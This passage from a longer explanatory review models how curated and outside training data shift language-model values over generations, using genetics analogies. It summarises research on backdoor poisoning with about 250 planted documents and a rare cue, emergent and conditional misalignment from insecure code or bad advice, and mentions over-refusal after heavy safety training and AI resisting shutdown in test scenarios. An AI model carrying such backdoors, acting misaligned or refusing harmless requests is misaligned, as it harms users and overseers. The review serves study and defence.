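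Let *M* be the matrix that converts a change in the text model into the change that returns to it through the image model. The total effect is the original push plus all its returns, so *S* = *I* + *M* + *M*² + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, the rows of *M* are (−9/7, 6/7) and (6/7, 3/7), so *Su* = (−0.5, −2.5). The first number, and with it the reward, therefore falls by half a unit for each unit of curated share.

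However, the returns have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, and in this example they grow. The eigenvalues of *M*, the factors by which it stretches a change along each of two special directions, are about 0.78 and −1.64. A change along the second direction therefore reverses sign and grows by 64% on each round trip. Starting from zero, with one unit of curated share, the first number would be 1, then −1.14, 1.98, −3.45 and 5.22. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that repeated retraining settles at the point they analysed, but here it never would.

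The reversal can also happen in a loop that settles. If *u* and *g* stay the same but the rows of *M* are (0, 2) and (0.2, 0), the eigenvalues are about 0.63 and −0.63, so every disturbance dies out. The first number starts at 1, then goes to −1, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.24, and eventually settles at −1.67. More curation therefore lowers the model's alignment, and by more than in the original example.

Suppose the first number is how often A's model admits doubt and the second is how long its answers are. A's curated examples admit more doubt but are also shorter. B trains on A's short answers, and its model starts to leave out the doubts. A then trains on B's confident text. The curated examples add one unit of doubt directly, but shortening the answers removes two units through B. The other entry, 0.2, means that more doubt makes the answers A gets back from B slightly longer.

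In this loop, curation can backfire even when the curated examples match the reward perfectly. If A's curators wanted shorter answers as much as they wanted more doubt, *g* would be (1, −1), the same as *u*. The self-influence would still be negative (−0.33 before dividing by 1 − *h*).

Such a reversal requires a strong response from the other model. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence under a general condition that is stricter than necessary, since the loop with eigenvalues of ±0.63 settles without meeting it. In a linear system like this one, their condition would keep the combined returns below one fifteenth of the original push. Curation could then backfire only if its direction were already more than 86° from the rewarded one, and so barely helped to begin with.

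Stronger selection never has this effect in the one-trait genetic model. On the island, the equilibrium 1 − *m*/*s* always rises with *s*, and with two populations, stronger curation by A never lowers A's trait. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the same result if a single number describes each model. *S* is then 1/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the factor by which a change in one model is multiplied after passing through the other model and back, and *S* is positive whenever the loop settles.

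A reversal therefore requires at least two traits. It can happen because training on one trait changes another, as with doubt and answer length, or because some traits come back more strongly than others. Suppose A's curators want two independent traits equally, and their examples raise the first by 1 unit but lower the second by 0.9. If only the second comes back through B, at half strength on each round trip, the loss grows to 1.8 and outweighs the gain. If all traits came back equally strongly and none affected another, *S* would change only the size of the push and could not reverse its effect. The genetic formula omits this risk because it covers one trait at a time.

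Zhang and colleagues also simulated a larger system that does settle. Each of its two models had 24 numbers in 12 pairs. The second model rotated each pair by an angle between −80° and 85° and shrank it by a different amount. They varied the coupling strength, and the results after 100 rounds matched their formulas. At every strength, the immediate effect of the curated data was to push both models in a helpful direction.

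In this simulation, slightly more curation of the first model improved that model's alignment whether the coupling between the models was weak or strong. The second model's alignment improved when the coupling was weak but got worse when it was strong. This confirms that a loop can make a helpful change harmful, though the harm was to the second model, not the one with the extra curation.

### Warm and cool pictures

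In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that one model got worse with more curation of its own data. They trained two image generators, starting with 25,000 real pictures. One generator's reward favoured warm colours, from red to yellow, and the other's favoured cool ones, from cyan to blue. Both rewards also included a small penalty for pictures whose colour statistics differed from those of CIFAR-10 as a whole. A formula, rather than human judges, calculated the rewards.

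In each round, each generator trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half curated. Zhang and colleagues tested six settings, varying how many of each generator's curated pictures came from the other generator. They then repeated each setting with 2,000 more curated pictures for the warm generator, which raised the curated share of its data from 50% to 60%. They measured the rewards after 54 rounds, when the generators had nearly stopped changing.

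| Warm generator's curated pictures that came from the cool one | Cool generator's curated pictures that came from the warm one | Effect of more curation on the warm generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Rose |
| 20–30% (two settings) | 40% or more | Rose |
| 20% | 30% | Rose |
| More than 30% | Less than 40% | Fell |
| 70% | 80% | Hardly changed |

More curation helped the warm generator when it had made most of its curated pictures itself. In the two settings where 20% of those pictures came from the cool generator, the gain was larger when the cool generator trained on more of the warm generator's pictures, because the cool generator's output then became less cool. The two-population model also predicts this benefit.

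In the setting where the warm generator's reward fell, the cool generator's rose. Zhang and colleagues explain that the warm generator's curated data contained so many of the cool generator's pictures that the data as a whole pushed the model away from warm colours. So *u* pointed the wrong way here, whereas in the example with the text and image models, *u* pointed the right way and the loop reversed it.

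The 2,000 extra pictures also came partly from the cool generator, so the test raised the inflow share along with the curated share. If 40% of the curated pictures were from the cool generator, its share of the warm generator's training data would rise from 20% to 24%. Genetic theory allows a trait to decline when *m* and *s* rise together, so the result doesn't show that stronger selection is harmful at a constant inflow. But it does show that a developer can't assume adding curated data will help if other models produced much of it.

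In the most strongly linked setting, neither generator got what its curators wanted. To become warmer, the warm generator needed warm pictures from the cool one. But the cool generator's reward function gave warm pictures low scores, so neither colour could become established. The colours swung back and forth in the early rounds. With the smaller curated share, both generators at first made cool pictures, and with the larger share both made warm ones. Both generators eventually settled close to the colours of the real pictures, which made up at least 40% of every training set.

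The cool generator's reward fell close to zero or below in the settings where at least 40% of its curated pictures came from the warm generator. When all of them came from the warm generator, the cool generator's own pictures gradually turned warm, and this happened sooner when the warm generator had more curation. One company's extra curation can therefore undo another's, even if neither intends it.

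The rewards were also easy to satisfy in unwanted ways. In several settings, many pictures became blurry patches of almost a single colour, with no recognisable animal or vehicle. They scored well because the reward depended mostly on colour.

### Changes that a developer's own tests miss

Zhang and colleagues tested language models using two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. One copy had to summarise long news articles in a single sentence, and the other had to paraphrase short texts. To make the exchange as strong as possible, they trained each copy only on data from the other, with no real data. The summariser therefore trained on short texts and the paraphraser on long articles, but the researchers still tested each copy on its original task.

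The summariser's reward was highest for 12-token outputs that included the article's most frequent words and didn't copy whole phrases. The paraphraser's reward favoured outputs about as long as the input, with few contractions and a moderate amount of copying. On their own tasks, both copies' rewards hardly changed during training. But when Zhang and colleagues gave each copy the other's test texts and scored the answers with its own reward function, the rewards rose. The training had changed the models, but mainly in how they handled texts outside their usual tests.

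Zhang and colleagues call this *preference domain mismatch*. It can hide a conflict between two developers' preferences as well as an improvement. Suppose A uses only medical questions to test whether its model admits doubt, and most of the text the model takes in from B's model is casual conversation. A's model might become much more confident in conversation while its score on the medical test stays the same. A would then think the trait had survived training on B's text, although it had survived only on medical questions.

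The researchers did not vary the amount of curation in the Qwen test, so it provides no evidence on whether curation can backfire in a language model. Among trained models, they saw this only in the image generators. Hue is at best a stand-in for a value, and so is summary quality measured by length and word overlap. A short formula can score both, but whether a model should admit doubt or refuse a request depends on the situation, and reasonable curators disagree about it. A conflict between warm and cool colours is also more direct than most disagreements between AI companies, which would probably all prefer an honest chatbot to a dishonest one.

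Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as "stress tests and existence proofs". They give the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as an example of a conflict that arises naturally. Earlier studies they cite found that training for helpfulness alone can make a model unsafe, and that heavy safety training can make it refuse harmless requests. If one developer emphasised helpfulness and another emphasised harmlessness, each model could pick up the other's emphasis by training on its text.

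They suggest that developers look for early signs of a reversal by changing the curated share slightly and measuring how each model responds. This would be easier than simulating many generations, but estimating the formula's matrices accurately for a large model is still unsolved. Even a direct trial would need to include the other developer's next model. If A retrained once with more curated data and tested the result straight away, it would see only the immediate effect. In the example with doubt and answer length, that test would show an improvement of one unit, and the decline would begin only after B had trained on A's new answers.

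## How strong is curation in practice, and does it last?

The formulas so far use an assumed, constant strength of curation, such as an *s* of 0.1 for A's filter. A real developer would have to measure it and check whether it stays the same from one generation to the next. Plant and animal breeders have a similar problem when they choose parents and want to know how much better the offspring will be.

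### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder keeps seed only from plants whose average height is 10 cm above the field's average. This 10 cm gap is called the *selection differential*. The offspring will exceed the field's average by less than 10 cm, because some of the chosen plants owed their height to good soil. *Heritability*, written *h*², is the share of the variation in height that parents predictably pass on. If it is 0.3, the offspring will be about 3 cm taller than the field's average. Hill (2012), in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, points out that this prediction for the next generation requires no knowledge of how many genes are involved or what they do.

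*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* splits the differential into two parts, so that

response = *h*² × *i* × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the trait and *i*, the selection intensity, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* gives another version, for breeders who choose parents by a score, such as a prediction from DNA. The response is then the intensity, times the standard deviation of the plants' genetic values, times the correlation between those values and the scores. A breeder can therefore make faster progress by being choosier, by starting with more varied plants, or by scoring them more accurately.

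### Two answers out of six

A five-week research project in 2026 applied this reasoning to value dynamics, or how a model's values change when it trains on selected outputs. The researcher fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two values, a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it ranked highest, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on prompts held back from training.

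The *spread* is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt, and the *agreement* is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. Both are averages over all the prompts in a round. The expected shift is

shift = spread × agreement

This is the breeders' second formula without the intensity. The intensity is close to 1 when a judge keeps the best two of six answers and its scores are roughly bell-shaped. The project also assumed that training moves the model all the way to the average of the kept answers, as if heritability were 1.

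Over 340 rounds, the average of the kept answers predicted the next measured value fairly well, with a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change. Spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because agreement was calculated from the same judge scores that decided which answers to keep.

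Forecasting a whole run from its first round is a harder test. When the researcher held spread and agreement at their first-round values, the forecast of the final value had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast that assumed no change. When the researcher added random noise of the size seen in the data, 89% of the final values fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, so the ranges were a little too wide.

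The average error from assuming no change is also the average change in values, which was 0.31 in the first round and 0.43 over four rounds, so most of the movement came early. For a trait that began at 50% of outputs, a move to 81% in one round corresponds to an *s* of about 0.77. A's filter, which raised the rate of admitted doubt from 84% to 85%, had about the same effect as a judge with an agreement of 0.04. A judge that picks among several answers can evidently curate far more strongly than a filter that removes a few bad ones.

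These were short runs, though, and they tested two values that the models had only just acquired. The score for insecure code came from three questions about the model's coding habits rather than from code it wrote. Values that a large model has built up over its whole training might be harder to change.

### When the answers stop varying

If all six answers to a prompt are alike, the spread is zero and the judge's choice makes no difference. If only 1% of a model's answers show a trait, 94% of prompts will produce six answers without it, and even a perfect judge cannot select for the trait on those prompts. Keeping two of six answers can at most triple a rare trait's share, so by the earlier argument about growth and inflow, the trait disappears once more than two thirds of the data come from outside sources that lack it.

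Selection can also stall when a model shows a behavior at a middling rate. If a model always admits doubt about medicine and never about law, its overall rate might be 50%, but either all six answers to any one question would admit doubt or none would, so selection would have no difference to act on.

*The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* includes a simulation without new mutations. Average fitness rises steadily at first, then more slowly as the population becomes more uniform, and it can't exceed the fitness of the fittest type present at the start. Breeders call such a plateau a selection limit.

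In one stalled run, the value dynamics researcher added answers from the original base model to the six candidates. This restored the spread, and the judge's preference could shift the value again. So although outside text can dilute the results of curation, it can also help if the curator gets to choose from it. In another run, where the value had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answers. Agreement became −1 and the value fell. The researcher tried each intervention only once.

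### Judges that change their minds

Agreement can change while *s* stays the same. If half the answers have a trait, the spread is 0.5, and an agreement of 0.2 raises the share to 60%, which corresponds to an *s* of one third. If 90% have it, the spread is 0.3, and the same *s* raises the share by only about three percentage points, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.1. When nearly all answers share the trait, most of the differences in a judge's scores come from something else, such as length or tone. So a judge's agreement can halve even if its preferences have not changed.

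In the value dynamics runs, agreement changed from round to round, and this caused most of the remaining error in the forecasts. Training kept altering the answers the judge chose between, and a judge that favoured risky answers in one set might not favour them in the next. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, the changes were large enough that some values rose and others fell. The sign of *s* was not constant in those runs, and no one could have predicted the direction of a run from first-round measurements.

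Human curators' preferences may change too. Wei and colleagues study preferences that adapt to a model's outputs, and they cite experiments in which people who used a biased AI writing assistant shifted their opinions on the topic. In their equations, users' preferences move a fraction *β* of the way towards the average of the model's current outputs in each round.

We can learn little about the effect of this movement from their image experiments, because they set *β* to 0.01, and at least 82% of the users' original preference remained after 20 rounds. The model that came to produce almost nothing but aeroplanes had users who wanted aeroplanes from the start, and strong selection with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result. In further tests, changing *β* mainly affected how quickly the preferences moved.

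The proof that enough reference data leads to a single end state is also very conservative. At the preference strength used in the experiments, it covers only mixes that are less than about one part in ten billion synthetic. The runs with 90% real images stayed balanced even though they were far outside that range.

Wei and colleagues also tried choosing the reference data to protect particular outputs. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, although the simulated users preferred aeroplanes. A mix of real images weighted towards those four classes achieved this when it made up a third of the training data, whereas an even mix failed even at half. A could do something similar by adding a fixed set of good examples to every generation, so that the trait would not depend entirely on the current judge.

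### What pretraining leaves behind

Curation mostly happens late in training, whereas most scraped web text enters during pretraining. Work by Ji and colleagues that began in 2024 suggested that late curation doesn't completely overwrite what a model learned earlier, so the web text used in pretraining can still matter. They reported that models resist further training and tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

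To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faced a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and behaved well. Another model got documents in which the AI behaved badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations.

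The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good documents and 51% for the one with the bad documents. The good documents described situations like those in the questions, which made the test easier, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions with no matching documents. After both models had the same fine-tuning and preference training, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with the good documents 9%.

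In the same study, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. A bad influence in pretraining therefore doesn't always leave a bad trait in the final model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They trained each model only once, and all their questions were multiple choice.

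OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents on a model similar to o4-mini. It added them during *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training. On the questions from the original study, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and models trained on either usually did at least as well as models trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI thinks the documents may simply have made the topic of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, however the stories ended.

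Other results support a lasting effect from earlier training stages. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a description of the intended behaviour. Two models with the same later fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description the documents discussed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, and compared models that saw the reflections from the beginning with models that saw them only near the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, starting early rather than late lowered the rate of bad choices by 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The reduction was 19 points in a model with 3 billion parameters, which also had five times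 as much pretraining text.

It is unclear how much timing matters. Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as documents spread throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time with late documents and 13.2% with documents spread throughout. Minder and colleagues found that late insertion was enough to make a model resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its refusals, but not to change its broader priorities. The advantage of early insertion on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that presented the assistant in the same style as the reflections. A's final curation might therefore build on good habits from pretraining or leave them unused.

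### What later training removes

A trait can also fade when a model trains on unrelated data, even if nobody selects against the trait. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. The share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test set rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Scores on values also fell, though the models with an early start still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the drop in values scores.

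Ordinary post-training can do the same. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave two versions of a small model the same training, except that the last 500 million tokens of pretraining were general web text for one and text about safety for the other. After fine-tuning, both refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training that rewarded helpfulness then lowered the web version's refusal rate by 32 percentage points and the safety version's by 24. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors, the refusal rates fell by 17 and 6 points.

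Both training methods rewarded something other than refusal, and refusal declined as a side effect. In the genetic model, *s* can be above zero for the trait a developer is curating and below zero for one it has overlooked. The protection largely disappeared when other text followed the safety text, and shrank to about half a point in a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Lu and colleagues found that the protected model also refused more harmless requests, so some of the refusal it kept was undesirable.

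Post-training can strengthen a trait it targets. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic situations. The improvements spread beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reversal. Its models chose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. One model, with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens of documents favouring the charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured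 the cheapest crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples showed what to do in a conflict, and all of them chose the cheapest crew. The curated share of the data was therefore zero for this choice, and the model moved by more than the two points or so expected if it copied its data in proportion. The usual tests would have missed the change, because both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation.

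### Leaving curation until the end

Suppose A's model starts with the trait in 90% of its outputs, and a tenth of each generation's data comes from sources that never contain it. If A curates the mixed data each generation with an *s* of 0.2, the trait appears in 63% of outputs after ten generations. If A curates only once, in the tenth generation and at the same strength, it appears in 36%. To reach 63% with that single round, A would need an *s* of about 0.73.

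The value dynamics results suggest that a perfect judge that kept two of every six answers would raise the share of outputs with the trait from 31% to 75% in one round. But after 30 generations without curation, only about 4% of outputs would have the trait, and the same judge could raise that only to 11% in one round. Curating every generation, even at an *s* of 0.2, would have kept the share above 55%.

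If the model loses a trait, A's staff can write new examples of it instead of relying on selection. Fine-tuning on such examples quickly teaches the behavior they cover. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven rules, the models followed those five almost perfectly, even without earlier training on the charter documents. On the two rules left out of the examples, the largest model scored 19% without that earlier training and 53% with it. A final round of fine-tuning can therefore replace earlier curation in the situations A thinks to include, but in other situations the model still depends partly on its earlier training.

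Later training also weakens the effect of curation. If it removes a quarter of a trait's share in each generation, *s* has to be above 0.25 for a rare trait to persist, even with no outside data. If a tenth of the data comes from outside, *s* has to be above about 0.33. A could reduce the loss by mixing old safety examples into each later stage, as in the chemistry test, but it would then be curating throughout training.

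## Does the share of outside data matter, or the number of examples?

All the thresholds so far limit the outside share of the data, so ten bad examples should do less harm in a large training set than in a small one. Conservation biologists, by contrast, aim for about one migrant per generation to keep isolated populations of a species from drifting apart, whether a population has a hundred animals or ten thousand. If outside training data worked the same way, a developer couldn't protect its model by adding more data of its own.

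### One migrant per generation

Gilestro found that the migrant rule holds in a retraining loop without curation. In each generation, a learner takes *n* samples of its parent's output, adds *M* fresh real samples (a count, unlike the inflow share *m*), and reproduces the frequencies in the combined set. Diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen samples differ. If *M* is much smaller than *n*, diversity settles at about 2*M*/(2*M* + 1) of the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation therefore preserves about two thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten preserve about 95%, however many samples the learner inherits.

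To see why *n* drops out, pick two samples and trace their ancestry back. In each earlier generation, there is a chance of about 1/*n* that both are copies of the same sample, which makes them identical. There is a chance of about 2*M*/*n* that one of them came fresh from the real data, in which case they differ as often as two random pieces of real data do. The second event is 2*M* times as likely as the first, so it comes first with probability 2*M*/(2*M* + 1). A larger *n* makes both events rarer by the same factor. (One migrant animal brings two gene copies, so it counts as *M* = 2 and keeps four fifths of the diversity.)

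The curve has no threshold, and Gilestro chose to aim for 95% diversity. To reach that level, the exact copier needed 5% real data, which was ten samples in a set of about 200. In a set of 20,000, the same ten samples would be 0.05%.

Rare items need more fresh samples, for the same reason that Riis's model lost rare words. Keeping an item that makes up one in ten thousand real samples takes at least ten thousand fresh samples per generation. The samples also have to be about the right subject. Gilestro split 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of using the same amount of real data. Using all of it on one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten kept 7%.

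### Why the count doesn't protect a curated trait

The cancellation works because drift weakens as the training set grows. Selection doesn't weaken, because a filter that discards a tenth of the confident guesses discards the same fraction whether the set has two hundred examples or two million.

Suppose ten examples in each generation come from a source that never admits doubt, and A curates with an *s* of 0.1. In a training set of 200, *m* is 5%, and the continent-island formula puts A's trait at 50%. In a set of two million, *m* is 0.0005%, and A keeps nearly all of the trait. To swamp the trait in the larger set, the source would have to supply 200,000 examples per generation, compared with 20 in the smaller one. Selection outweighs drift roughly when *s* is well above 1/*n*, so in training sets this large even weak curation outweighs drift.

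The fresh samples also maintain the outside source's diversity, not A's. Without curation, A's average rate of admitted doubt would end up at the outside rate whether *M* was one or a thousand, at a speed that depends on the share. Half the gap closes in about 14 generations at an *m* of 5%, but would take about 140,000 with ten outside examples in two million. Over the handful of generations that a real model family goes through, drift in such a large set would hardly change a common habit either, so the migrant rule matters mostly for rare items and small training sets.

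### The 250 documents

Gilestro claims that a well-known result about large models follows the same rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to teach them an unusual behaviour that appears only after a rare cue. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

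This result resembles the migrant rule, but only loosely. Gilestro's formula describes a balance that a line of models reaches over many generations, whereas Souly and colleagues trained each model once, so there was no drift for the planted documents to offset. The formula also predicts that 100 samples should do nearly as well as 250 (99.5% against 99.8%), but 100 documents failed to install the behaviour. That looks more like a minimum amount of training on the planted examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training updates on them before it learns the behaviour.

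The size of the training set made no difference because the rest of the data was unrelated to the cue. Wherever the cue appeared in training, the unusual behaviour followed, so the planted documents made up close to 100% of the examples containing the cue for every model. The share-based theory is therefore consistent with the finding if *m* is measured among the examples relevant to the behaviour rather than across the whole dataset. In a fine-tuning version of the experiment, the amount of unrelated data again made little difference. The researchers always matched the planted examples with an equal number showing the desired behaviour without the cue, so the ratio between the two never changed.

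An aligned trait differs from a planted behaviour because A's curated examples answer the same kinds of question as the outside text but give different answers. There is also less reason to expect a planted behaviour to last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened it. A behaviour that needs a rare cue will also seldom appear in a model's published outputs, so the model's successor would train on few examples of it unless the original documents were still in the data.

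### When two answers compete

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. In some of the datasets, the wrong solutions all followed one false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common in these datasets, the models assigned about half the probability to the right answer. This was true with 5,000 problems and also for a larger model trained on 1.4 million, so hundreds of times more false examples gave the false rule no advantage as long as the number of right examples increased in proportion.

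Changing the balance did matter. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false answer a higher probability than the right one in 72% of test pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. These figures don't measure how often the models would actually give each answer. The share decides the outcome here, much as it does in the genetic model.

Wrong answers displace the right one less when they differ from each other. When each right solution came with four random errors, a model that copied frequencies would have given the right answer 20% of the probability, but Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. A might therefore be changed less by text from many outside models with different bad habits than by the same amount of text from models that all bluff in the same way. This is at best suggestive for a commercial chatbot, because the largest models in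 these experiments had about 3 billion parameters and the tests of unequal shares used smaller ones.

### Bad examples that change unrelated behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

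Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character that would plausibly give it, which also brings out that character's other behaviour. The researchers found an internal feature that responds to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

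Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

| Share of bad examples | Subtly wrong health advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 0% |
| 75% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 61.5% | 17.7% |

Because the total was fixed, the number of bad examples rose with their share, so the table alone can't show which one matters. In a later experiment, described in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice with no good examples mixed in. After training on the full set of 5,900 examples, about 45% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set, or about 295 examples, had roughly the same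 effect, while training on 1% had little.

So about 300 bad examples are enough when there are no good examples to counter them. In the health mixtures, the same number made up 5% of the data, and the score stayed at or near zero. The two experiments used different models, topics and graders, but the gap is so wide that the 5,700 good examples in the mixture are the most likely reason for it. The number of bad examples seems to matter up to a few hundred, by which point the model has learned the behaviour, and after that the rest of the data matters more.

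Counting also treats every example as equal, and Paulo and colleagues showed that this is wrong. They estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers from 20% to 60% of the time, depending on which 5% of the bad advice they selected. The inflow share has the same weakness because it counts a mildly careless answer as much as a dangerous one.

### How much good data it takes

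A small amount of good data can help a lot if it is the right kind. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad examples from four fields, then repeated the training with 5% extra data, about 270 ordinary helpful answers on general subjects.

| Field of the bad examples | Misaligned answers to general questions | With 5% good data | Bad answers within the field | With 5% good data |
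|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 52% | 52% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.3% | 23% | 21% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 4.4% | 52% | 52% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 17% | 17% |

The good answers removed most of the general misalignment but barely reduced the bad advice itself. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, although its general misalignment after training on bad medical advice was still 11%. Each figure comes from a single run.

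Good data seem to work best on the kinds of question they cover, which may explain why this result differs from the health mixtures, where 10% good data still left 49% of answers misaligned. The good examples in those mixtures were health advice, while Kaczér and colleagues added examples on general subjects, which were much closer to the test questions. A's curated medical answers might therefore do little for how its model answers questions about money.

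*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, but its results are less reassuring. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

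Raising the insecure share from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate under the coding instruction only from 22% to 25%. If the overall share determined the rate, the rate should have risen much more. But the good data were chat answers, so nearly everything the model saw in a coding format was insecure at both shares. The 250 documents likewise supplied nearly all the training data that contained their cue.

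Dubiński and colleagues also tried mixing good and bad data of the same form, using recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to some of them up to 9% of the time.

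The order of training matters too. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure coding answers, 35 training steps with four secure answers each lowered its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. Neither the number nor the overall share of bad examples would predict that drop. But the repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 good chat examples after the insecure code, and it still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the coding instruction as without it, although the rate was by then low, at 0.41%.

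### Do the curves show a threshold?

For health advice, the misalignment score starts to rise somewhere between 10% and 25% bad data and then climbs steadily. The score was 0.2% at 10% bad data and 5.8% at 25%, whereas a score proportional to the share of bad data would have been 6% and 15%. For insecure code, the rise comes much later and is steeper, with most of the increase after 90%. Neither curve has an obvious jump, and the rises start at such different points that no single safe percentage applies to both fields.

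Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for such a percentage by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data in code, finance, health and law. Their plots show a clear moral decline only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and none for code. But elsewhere in the paper they put the threshold at 50%, and in the conclusion they warn that 10% is enough for a dramatic loss of safety. The late decline in the plots and the resilience after bad code roughly agree with Wang and colleagues' results, but it would be unwise to take an exact threshold from a paper that gives such different figures.

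The tests may account for part of the flat stretch at low shares. In the OpenAI mixtures, the feature for dubious characters was already more active with 5% bad data, even though the models still scored about zero for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual questions. Under the coding instruction, misalignment on some questions appeared suddenly past a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained extra models to check the peaks and found that chance did not explain them.

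These experiments can't test the migration threshold, because each covers only one round of fine-tuning and the threshold concerns where a trait settles after many generations. If a habit responded to bad data as weakly as the health model did at 10%, each new model would lose most of the habit that came in with the outside data, and A could keep its trait with less curation than the formula requires. But that weak response was in general behaviour. The behaviour actually present in the data spreads much more readily, as the unchanged bad advice in Kaczér and colleagues' models shows, and the next generation would learn from that behaviour.

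### Choosing the measure

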